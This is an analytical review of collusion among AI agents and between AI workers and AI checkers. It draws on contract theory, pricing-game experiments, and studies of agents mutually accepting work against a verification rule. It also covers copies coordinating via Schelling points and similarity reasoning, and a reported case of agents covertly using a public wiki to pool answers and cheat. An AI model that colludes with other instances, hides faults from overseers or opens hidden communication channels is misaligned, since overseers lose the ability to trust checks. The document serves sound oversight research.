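The same reasoning gives the size of the reward. Suppose an agent's work has a fault, and hiding it is worth 10 to the agent. It would give up as much as 10 for the supervisor's silence. Favours usually lose value on the way, because the two have to pay each other in roundabout or secret ways. If half of any favour reaches the supervisor, silence is worth at most 5 to it, so an honest report must earn it at least 5. In general, the reward s has to satisfy

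s ≥ k · G,

where G is what hiding the fault is worth to the agent and k is the share of a favour that reaches the supervisor. A contract that meets this condition is collusion-proof, meaning that it leaves the two with no deal that benefits both.

In Tirole's model, the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts. If a contract allowed a side deal, the principal could write the outcome of that deal into the contract and pay the supervisor directly. But this principle can fail when some supervisors are more willing to collude than others. If only one supervisor in ten would take a favour and the principal can't tell which, paying all of them 5 for every fault they report may cost more than the occasional hidden fault.

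The principal can also reduce k or G. If only a tenth of a favour reaches the supervisor, a reward of 1 is enough. If the agent loses 6 instead of 10 when a fault comes to light, the reward can fall from 5 to 3. But this smaller loss, while making collusion easier to prevent, also gives the agent less reason to avoid faults.

In the late 1990s, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort extended the theory of collusion-proof contracts to colluders who keep secrets from each other. They model the side deal as a contract designed by an imaginary mediator who tries to maximize the colluders' combined payoff. The mediator has to get each colluder to reveal what it knows and agree to take part. These requirements rule out some deals, so the principal has to guard only against the rest.

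They also showed that dividing oversight between several supervisors can make collusion cheaper to prevent. In the example, suppose two supervisors both find the fault, and the principal rewards only the first to report it. The agent now has to split the same 10 between them to keep both silent. If it gives each 5, each receives only 2.5, so any reward above 2.5 is enough to break the deal.

This saving disappears if the supervisors act as one. Together they give up a single reward of, say, 3 by staying silent, and the agent can make up for that with a favour of 6, so the principal has to offer 5 again. Supervisors that are copies of one another, or of the agent, may be especially likely to act this way.

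Rewards can also be too high. Suppose the agent produces a fault on purpose so that the supervisor can report it, and the supervisor compensates the agent for its loss of 10. If half of this payment is lost in transfer too, the supervisor must give up 20, so staging faults is profitable once the reward exceeds 20. The safe range in this example is between 5 and 20. If favours passed between them without loss, both limits would be 10, leaving no margin for error.

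If the supervisor can forge proof, a reward for reporting faults also encourages inventing them. Suppose the principal detects a fifth of false reports and the reward is 5. A false report then earns 4 on average before any penalty, so the penalty for a detected false report has to be above 20 to make inventing faults unprofitable.

### When the supervisor wants the agent to succeed

A supervisor may hide an agent's fault even if it receives nothing in return. Suppose it would give up 3 units of reward to see the agent pass the check, and the agent can offer it favours worth up to 5. Silence is then worth up to 8 to the supervisor, so the reward for an honest report must be at least 8. Preventing favours altogether would lower that minimum only to 3.

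The two amounts don't add up if the supervisor cares about the agent's final position instead of the pass itself. Suppose it values each unit the agent has left, after paying for any favour, at w. If the agent gives up t, the supervisor's gain from silence is

0.5t + w(10 − t).

This is largest when t is 10 or 0, so the reward has to be at least 5 or 10w, whichever is higher. A mildly sympathetic supervisor (w = 0.3) costs the principal no more than a selfish one. With w = 0.8, the reward has to be 8, and the supervisor would protect the agent without any favour or prior understanding.

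All these sums assume that the supervisor values the reward in full. If it values each unit of reward at only m, the condition for the supervisor that wants the agent to pass becomes

m · s ≥ 5 + 3.

The reward has to be 80 when m is 0.1, and no reward is enough when m is zero. A reward of 80 is likely to be far above the level at which staging or inventing faults becomes profitable for anyone who does value rewards, such as an agent that can share in the payment.

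The principal may still be able to influence a supervisor that ignores rewards but cares about the agent's final position. The principal could independently recheck some of the work and give the agent a penalty of 30 for each hidden fault it finds, compared with 10 for each reported one. If rechecks find more than a third of hidden faults, hiding a fault is worse for the agent on average than reporting it, so the supervisor will report it. This doesn't work if the same supervisor does the rechecking, or if it cares only about the agent passing the current check.

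A contract can't influence a supervisor that cares about neither rewards nor what happens to the agent. Such a supervisor may still report honestly, out of habit or because of how it was selected or trained, but the principal would have to test it on work with known faults to find out.

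## Tests of these methods on language-model agents

Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with only a table of estimates, an agent built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, starts with general strategies absorbed from human writing, which includes plenty about pricing and cartels. A Q-learner also updates its table as it plays, while the language models in the experiments below do not change during the game. Everything such an agent has learned since the game began is in its prompt, the text it receives each round. The prompt contains its instructions, a record of recent rounds and often some notes the agent wrote earlier.

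A designer can easily read, edit or delete the text. But these agents have no learning rate or table of estimates to adjust. They also have no discount factor, so the designer can only ask them in the prompt to care about long-run profit.

### High prices without instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learners. The prompt asked for long-run profit and did not mention coordination. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how much they colluded. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices up partly out of concern about price wars.

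What the agents write sounds like the threat of punishment in repeated-game theory, but it may not be why they act. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also records what agents did after a rival undercut them. Four sellers competed in each market, using the cheapest models from four developers with reasoning at its lowest setting. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each kind of market ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

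| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
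| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

With four GPT sellers, prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers. The negative index therefore does not mean that the sellers competed.

The threat of retaliation explains little of this. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals charge the monopoly price earns 0.34 instead of 0.20, so it gains by undercutting unless something deters it. After round 30, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five. Even at that rate, retaliation could in theory deter a patient seller if it meant a permanent price war, but in the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less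 and earned more, and the Gemini sellers did not close the gap.

High opening prices and inertia fit the evidence better. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices generally fell during the first 30 rounds and then barely changed, but four of the all-Gemini markets never left 3.00. Each seller in those four markets earned less than half the competitive profit, and any one of them could have earned more than ten times as much by charging 1.50. No cartel would choose this outcome. The sellers resemble the Q-learners that stopped exploring before they discovered that undercutting was profitable.

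On average, mixing models from different developers made no significant difference to collusion, although sellers that behave differently should find it harder to settle on a common price. Markets that included Gemini tended to settle at higher prices because Gemini's starting prices were the highest, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling at all. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. A designer would need to know how particular models behave before relying on a mixture, and to check again whenever a developer released a new model.

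Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a similar pricing game with three to eight agents. All had the same wholesale costs, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

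In repeated-game theory, eight sellers can sustain the monopoly price if the cheapest seller takes the whole market and the discount factor is at least 0.875. But Anthropic does not report forcing one seller to cut its price to see how the others would respond, so the matching prices could equally come from copies of one model reasoning alike.

Reasoning alike can hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents running on the same model also converged on minor choices. When 30 of them started building a game together, 18 chose the same name for their branches of the code.

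### Two agents that check each other's work

Markets are awkward for testing interventions on language models because a new agent may not price competitively to begin with. In a two-seller pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), new sellers opened near the highest price the prompt allowed, which was above the monopoly price. Replacing a colluding seller therefore ended the coordination by pushing prices up.

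Cahyono therefore used an environment that Shi, Zhang and Yang had introduced earlier in 2026. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work through a series of episodes. In each episode, they check different pieces of code for bugs and record their answers. After sending two short messages each, they decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. They must base this verdict on the partner's complete log of everything it did during the task. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but a message can hold only 200, so the agents can never send a complete log and must always reject to comply with the rule.

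The reward creates the opposite incentive. An agent gets 10 points for correctly judging its partner's work, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges the agent's work. The table shows one agent's reward when both have done their tasks correctly, as they usually have.

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 20 | 10 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 0 |

An agent earns 10 points more by accepting its partner's work, whatever the partner does. Unlike sellers in the two-price game, these agents therefore need no threat, memory or patience to accept each other's work. In theory, they will do so as soon as they value the reward more than the rule. Shi and colleagues found mutual acceptance in 94 per cent of their runs, across ten models. Sometimes the agents openly agreed to it, and sometimes one agent quietly relaxed the rule first.

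### What stopped it and what did not

Cahyono tested what happens after the habit has formed. Pairs of agents played with the reward in place until both had accepted in the same episode twice. Cahyono then saved the record and restarted from it under different interventions, usually for five more episodes. Using the same starting record makes the interventions easier to compare. The study covers 45 saved records, 15 for each of three models, and 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

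| Intervention | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
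| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted, so the reward started the behaviour. Most agents kept accepting after the reward stopped, even with a notice in every episode that rewards had ended. By then they had nothing to gain by accepting, and the rule still required them to reject, so an agent that responded only to incentives and instructions would have gone back to rejecting. One DeepSeek agent noted privately: "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

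The penalty's weak effect is less surprising given its size. At ten points, it only cancels what an agent gains by correctly accepting its partner's work. Both agents are still better off if both accept, with 10 points each instead of none, and neither can gain by rejecting work that it knows to be correct. A larger penalty might have worked. The agents also had only four episodes to notice the penalty, whereas Q-learners in the penalty experiments had many thousands of rounds.

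The audit message, which told agents that they had broken the rule by accepting without the complete log, is harder to fit into the theory. The penalty was the same, so if only payoffs mattered, behaviour should not have changed. Yet the share for GPT-6-Luna fell to 19 per cent, though the other two models responded much less. For agents that adapt by reading, an explanation may have more effect than a fine, but how much more depends on the model.

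Wiping the whole memory ended mutual acceptance every time. Deleting only one kind of record left it in place in eight of the nine combinations of model and record. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, whose agents lost it completely when their old messages were deleted. DeepSeek agents seemed to keep it in every part of their memory.

In a small test on five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only their latest episodes after the reward stopped. With two episodes of memory, mutual acceptance stopped at once. With five, it continued in 24 per cent of the next five episodes and then disappeared, whereas agents with full memory kept it up in 72 per cent of episodes throughout. The agents with limited memory went back to the rule once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of the text they could see. The result resembles the theorem in which a fixed memory unravels punishments, but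 the cause is different because these agents had no threats to unravel.

### A new partner and a working channel

Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a new agent. Unlike Q-learners, whose strategies often work only with their old partners, the language-model agents had learned the more general rule that a summary is good enough. With the reward stopped, the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents still accepted in 73 per cent of their verdicts, the DeepSeek agents in 99 per cent and the Gemini agents in 56 per cent. The new agents always rejected, so the two members of a pair never both accepted.

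While the reward remained in place, newcomers soon learned to accept too. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted together at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs did so in every run under both conditions. Mutual acceptance also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different developer.

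The most effective change was to tell the agents that the character limit no longer applied, so they could send complete logs. Cahyono left their rewards and memories unchanged, and then planted faults in Bob's work. Agents that had been approving summaries without scrutiny now read the logs. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about as rarely as agents without memory did.

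These results come from one kind of task, and some may not hold for others. In a pilot with only five histories, GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code. They again kept the habit when the reward ended unannounced, but mutual acceptance occurred in only 1 of 25 episodes after the end was announced and in 1 of 20 after the audit message.

### Is this collusion?

There are reasons to call this behaviour collusion. The prompt told agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so compliance took priority over reward, but the agents broke the policy together, and each gained when the other did. Some pairs also agreed explicitly at the start, in five of Gemini's 15 histories and four of DeepSeek's 15. One Gemini agent proposed to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

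But it is hard to say who lost, because the principal had asked for both accurate verdicts and a standard of evidence that nobody could meet. Agents that followed the rule would have rejected good work in almost every episode. Many sensible employees would also have accepted a summary that was usually right, although they should have told somebody that the rule didn't work.

The agents also seem to have rarely covered for each other. Cahyono had an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the complete log, and told them that their partner would lose 10 points if they honestly answered "no". In 60 answers, no agent lied to protect its partner. When Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked for a favour, Alice accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases.

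Cahyono thinks the habit begins as a reasonable adaptation and becomes a problem when it outlasts the reward. That seems right, but "collusion" is a misleading word for it. Coordination means that what one agent does depends on the other, and here accepting was rewarded whatever the partner did. The agents that kept accepting alongside a newcomer who always rejected them were not coordinating with anybody. The experiment is better evidence about how language-model agents keep following a rule that no longer works than about how they sustain an arrangement that each would profit from breaking.

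### Written rules and enforced ones

Language-model agents can reach that kind of arrangement by dividing up a market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated two firms that each decide how much of two products to make. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that such firms tend to specialise, each leaving one product to the other. The new experiments compared firms under no rules, firms with a written ban on collusion in their prompt, and firms under an enforced version of the rules. Each condition had 90 runs across three models and the three pairings between them.

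A program automatically checks the public record for signs of collusion, such as high concentration or both firms changing output at the same time. A firm that triggers the program gets a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. Firms can earn back good standing, and every prompt includes a notice of the firm's current status.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The ban had about as little effect as theory predicts for an instruction that does not change the payoffs. It seemed to reduce collusion with Grok-4 Fast and increase it with GPT-5 Mini.

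For enforcement, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a simple condition,

p · S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a sanction, S its cost and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. In the two-price game, the extra profit is 0.4 per round. A fine of 35 per cent takes 0.245 from a seller earning 0.7, so it is too small even if detection is certain. A fine of 75 per cent takes 0.525 and is enough if the program catches at least 76 per cent of collusive rounds.

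The firms apparently didn't work this out in advance, because the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs. They seem to have needed to experience the sanctions or read about them in the notices, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The measure of success is also open to doubt, because the program punished firms for much the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion, namely how far firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was. Some firms may have learned to avoid these signs without competing much harder. Average total profit fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, which would normally suggest more competition, but the fines account for part of that fall.

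### Deposits and rewards for informing

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a bounty instead. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. The first member of a colluding group to report the others before they do any damage receives all their deposits. The reporting agent must also stake a deposit on its report, which it loses if the accused agents don't do what it predicted.

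With n colluders and a deposit of D each, an informer earns (n − 1) · D, which must exceed what an agent would get by keeping quiet. For two sellers in the two-price game with a discount factor of 0.95, the deposit must be above 8, as must the bounty for confessing. Larger groups need smaller deposits because an informer collects from more members.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots that compete for tasks and can talk freely. Each completed task paid 100. Without a deposit, every agent colluded. With the models' output at its least random, a deposit of 1,000 was enough to stop Gemini agents from colluding, while DeepSeek agents needed 2,000. At a higher level of randomness, it took a deposit of between 3,000 and 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero for all the models. In theory, the threshold is the same for anyone facing the same payoffs, so the differences between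 models must come from how they interpret the situation.

The safe deposit in the paper's theorem is much larger. It equals half the total profit from all the tasks, which covers the worst case, in which two agents take every task. With 1,000 tasks, the deposit would be 50,000 if the agents had no costs.

Both the bounty and the anonymity of informers affected how often DeepSeek agents colluded. When agents lost their deposits for colluding but earned nothing for informing, collusion fell as deposits grew, then rose again at very large deposits, reaching 53 per cent at 4,000. A rational agent would not collude more as the stakes went up. Removing anonymity raised collusion from 63 to 85 per cent at a deposit of 1,000.

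The paper also shows that the system's performance returns to normal under the scheme, but in those simulations the researchers decided beforehand that one agent would report the collusion. The colluding agents also make their deals in words. In a trial with real robots, for example, a small car let two robot arms bid against each other for its help. An agent that merely matches its rival's price has no such deal to report.

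### Watching the sellers talk

Monitoring what agents write is another option. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied markets where buyers and sellers both name prices. According to Cahyono's summary, monitoring combined with limits on the sellers' messages reduced coordination.

Agrawal and colleagues had another language model read each seller's reasoning and actions in every round and rate the evidence of coordination. They told it to count even strategies that a seller had only considered. This method can detect a plan before it affects prices, but a lower score could also mean that sellers had stopped writing such thoughts down.

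Theory gives little reason to expect much from restricting messages alone, because sellers can coordinate through prices they all see. Anthropic's agents coordinated this way with every direct channel closed. In a pilot of a similar double auction, Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and chat, but they read the public record of trades and kept asking the same price. That price was usually close to the competitive one, but they would have found a cartel's price from the record too.

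## Whether the methods carry over to AI instances facing an overseer

Companies that deploy an AI model usually run many instances and can have some check the work of others. Suppose two instances review each other's code, and each finds a fault. If both keep silent, each earns 0.7. If only one reports what it found, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. If both report, each earns 0.3. This is the two-price game, with silence as the high price, reporting as the low price, and the principal in place of the customers.

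The earlier thresholds for patience, memory and noise carry over only if the instances resemble the sellers in the market studies. Those sellers have separate interests and learn to coordinate over many rounds with the same partner. In the textbook case, they must also watch and punish each other to keep prices high. Instances of one model may not fit this description.

### Separate interests, repetition and punishment

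Copies of a program do not necessarily share a goal. The two Q-learners in the original pricing experiment had identical settings, and each still maximised its own profit. Two AI instances that each pursue a high score for themselves also have separate goals. But training could also give a model a goal that isn't about any one instance, such as getting the code released, which every copy would share.

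As with the team rewards described earlier, an instance that gives the other's score a weight of just over 0.43 does best to keep silent whatever the other does. An auditor can read such a weight in a pricing program's reward, but a language model's goals come from training and do not appear in its code.

Repetition also matters less for instances of a language model. Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to coordinate, and what they learned seldom worked with agents they hadn't trained with. Instances of the same model all start with everything it absorbed in training, so two that have never interacted may coordinate as if they had.

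Idowu and colleagues list repeated contact, mutual observation and credible punishment among the conditions for collusion between self-interested agents. Removing these conditions does not stop instances from coordinating if they share a goal, share a default, or expect their copies to choose as they do.

### Shared defaults

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people who cannot communicate can still meet by choosing a place and time that stand out, such as the main train station at noon. Economists call this a Schelling point. Language models explicitly look for Schelling points. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a game where two hospitals benefit from choosing the same option. The model picked "Alpha" because it came first in the alphabet and in the description, and expected the other side to reason the same way.

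Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts such as "Name a city" and measured how often pairs gave the same answer. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model matched 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. The second result is a problem for a principal who uses two copies of a model as checkers and hopes they will catch different faults.

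Raising the sampling temperature lowered agreement, but even at extreme settings the models matched more often than people did. Telling a model whether it faced an identical copy or another person changed its written reasoning but had little effect on its choices. A developer may therefore gain little by hiding from instances that they are copies.

Some kinds of matching are harder for larger groups. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in single-round games without communication. Pairs mostly did better than the Nash equilibrium, especially when they had to choose the same action, but teams were far less reliable.

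But if a single match is enough, a larger group makes coordination easier. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) built a game in which matching breaks a rule. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model take the same four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes hold two of the answers. The prompt forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's. All copies can write on a common wiki, but it has no search or page list, so a copy can read a page only by typing its exact title. The answers are random numbers, so a copy that lacks one must guess it or find a page where another copy posted it. Pages do not show who wrote on them, so no copy can single out another for punishment.

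Tan and colleagues measured how often copies correctly gave a missing answer after reading it on another copy's page. Across five models, this share rose from 17 per cent with 2 copies to 39 per cent with 16 and 56 per cent with 128. At 128 copies, it ranged from 13 per cent for Qwen3-32B to 93 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Copies of Qwen3-8B found each other largely because about half of their titles repeated the wording of the question.

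A search is more likely to succeed when more copies hold the answer. As a rough calculation, suppose each of these copies has a 20 per cent chance of posting the answer under the title that a searching copy tries. The search then succeeds 20 per cent of the time with one such copy and 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸) with eight. The measured rates rose more slowly, partly because a copy that tries an unusual title finds nothing however many others have posted. In the largest groups, copies also reacted to what they saw; those of Gemma 3 27B, for instance, posted more often after reading a longer page. Where coordination depends on threats, as in a cartel, each additional seller tends to make it harder to sustain.

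With 16 copies, the written rule reduced collusion in 8 of 14 models, but Gemma 3 27B still colluded in 73 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55 per cent of cases without the rule and never with it, so its copies could evidently coordinate but obeyed an instruction not to. On the whole, more capable models did not collude more.

### Expecting a copy to choose alike

Two instances can also coordinate by reasoning about each other. If an instance is certain that its copy will make the same choice, only two outcomes are possible, 0.7 each or 0.3 each, so the high price is best even in a single round. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1985.

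Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would give it the best evidence of a good outcome. An instance that prices high has good evidence that its copy does too, which favors pricing high. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. One instance's choice does not cause the other's, so each should take the other's price as given and price low.

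The argument does not require certainty. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for agents that are only partly alike. Let b be the probability, in one agent's view, that the other would make the same switch if it switched. In the two-price game, a seller gains 0.3 by pricing low, whatever its rival does, and loses 0.7 if its rival prices low. Two sellers that both price high therefore have no reason to switch when

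0.7b ≥ 0.3, or b ≥ 0.43.

Above that level, low prices also stop being an equilibrium, because a seller that raises its price expects its copy to follow often enough to make the increase worthwhile. The threshold is the same as the one for the discount factor under permanent punishment, because the seller weights its copy's immediate but uncertain response by the probability b, much as it discounts a rival's certain but delayed response by δ in the repeated game. Setting the discount factor to zero would therefore not prevent coordination between sufficiently similar sellers.

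Random choices do not help either. Suppose each instance carries out its intention with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses at random. Deciding to price low then changes both the instance's own price and the copy's price less often, so the 0.3 and the 0.7b shrink by the same factor and the threshold stays at 0.43. A designer would have to make the instances' reasoning diverge, for example by giving them different information, until b fell below 0.43.

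*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and colleagues, shows that agents can cooperate in a single round if they receive just one number that measures how different they are. In one example, two principals each submit a policy with a threshold. Each policy receives the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the sum is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. With the same rule in the two-price game, a principal that lowers its threshold to 0.9 makes its own agent price low 20 per cent of the time, which gains the principal 0.06. But the other agent also receives a larger number and prices low 10 per cent of the time, which loses the principal 0.07, so lowering the threshold leaves it worse off.

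When Oesterheld and colleagues started policies at random and let each learn the best response to the other, the policies generally ended up defecting. They became partly cooperative only after pretraining taught them to cooperate with copies and defect against randomly generated policies. A developer could avoid that sort of pretraining, but language models may pick up the same habit in some other way.

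Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave the models a score for how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models never cooperated at 0 and always cooperated at 100, having switched by a score of 60 to 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100, often arguing that it could not control the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent at a score of 80, then fell as the score rose further. The models mostly justified cooperation as the best choice for themselves, so they did not need to care about the other player to cooperate.

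Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they tended to rate that reasoning as very similar to their own. This could matter for oversight because a checker that reads a worker's reasoning gets the same kind of evidence.

But these results come from symmetric games, in which both players face the same choice. A worker deciding whether to leave a fault in its code and a checker deciding whether to report it face different choices, and it is less clear that either would treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Groups also cooperated less than pairs. Kundu and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on b raised to the power of the number of other players. When b is 0.9, this factor is 0.9 for a pair and 0.39 for ten agents.

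### Following the majority

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on a study published in *Science Advances*. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) is an earlier version of that study. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had chosen, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not rewarded for agreeing or told to agree.

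Most models followed the majority to some degree. If m is the share of agents that hold option A minus the share that hold option B, an agent chose A with a probability of about

P = ½ [tanh(β · m) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures the pull of the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold option A, so m is 0.2. With β at 1, an agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time, which just preserves the split. With β at 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo, it chooses A 82 per cent of the time, and the majority grows until everybody agrees.

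Full agreement requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. β also tends to fall as groups grow, so most models have a group size above which they practically never reach full agreement. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

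These agents exchanged no messages but saw each other's choices, so the experiment shows conformity rather than coordination between isolated copies. The models are also old. For a panel of checkers, the finding suggests keeping each verdict hidden until all of them have decided. This would prevent a small majority from swaying the other checkers, but copies could still make the same mistake independently.

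### Memory outside the agent

An instance that remembers nothing can still read what others have written down. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes a September 2026 report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who found thousands of messages between AI agents on a public German wiki. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), there were about 18,000 posts, and the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task allowed them to read the internet but not to write to it. They asked for answers and pooled results, which let them cheat by using each other's work.

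The agents' activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI discovered it. A developer can apparently close such a channel after finding it, but may not know of every one. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered. OpenAI also kept quiet about the problem for weeks, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

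These agents wrote to each other, so their coordination was not tacit, but the case shows that memory can lie outside the agent. Wiping all memory ended mutual acceptance among Cahyono's code checkers every time, but those agents had no other record to consult. An agent that loses its own notes can pick up the arrangement again from a shared wiki. A developer who relies on agents forgetting therefore has to control every place that instances can write to and later read, including shared files and code comments.

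### Different systems with separate tasks

If instances coordinate because they are copies of each other, a principal could use systems that differ. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that designers can readily avoid collusion among AI systems that answer questions, even very capable ones. Collusion becomes harder to establish as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge and roles. A principal could then have untrusted systems work on safety problems and other systems look for flaws in their answers. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks under what conditions collusion would be a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system.

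The argument is stronger when there are more checkers, if one honest report is enough to expose a fault. Suppose each of 20 checkers would keep silent with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, all of them keep silent only 12 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, they all keep silent 90 per cent of the time, so the 20 are no more likely to expose a fault than one checker would be.

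One reply to Drexler's argument is that sufficiently capable systems would recognise their common interest against the principal and find a way to act on it, whatever their differences. Nobody has proved this in general, and it is easy to describe possible systems that would betray each other. It seems more convincing to reply, more narrowly, that the argument depends on careful design and a large, varied group of systems. It is much less reassuring about two powerful systems facing each other with few restrictions, as when they debate in front of a judge. It also concerns systems that only answer questions, not agents that can use tools and leave notes.

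Experiments with today's models partly support Drexler. When Tan and colleagues mixed copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, the group colluded less than the weighted average of the two models alone. The two models tended to choose different page titles, so copies mostly coordinated with copies of the same model. Mixing therefore weakened coordination but left two smaller groups that could still coordinate. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of the same model did, but more often than people did. Developers train their models on overlapping data, so buying models from several developers may provide less variety than it seems to.

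### One developer behind every instance

Competing sellers choose their own programs, so anyone who wants them to use safer ones has to persuade or compel each seller. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue that this competition between designers itself protects against collusion. They simulated two Q-learners selling an identical product. Each designer chose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten possible values each, which gave 1,000 choices per designer and a million combinations. The researchers ran each combination 40 times.

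There was only one combination of settings in which neither designer could gain by changing its own. In that combination, both programs had a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22, and their prices were only slightly above the competitive level. The most collusive results required settings that the designers would not have chosen independently. Carissimo and colleagues therefore regard high prices between such programs as a sign that the designers colluded explicitly, which they call orchestration.

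One developer chooses the settings for all instances of an AI model, so the instances are orchestrated from the start. This helps if the developer wants honest checks, because the developer can limit the memory of every instance or change how all of them learn, and there is no rival designer who could gain by opting out.

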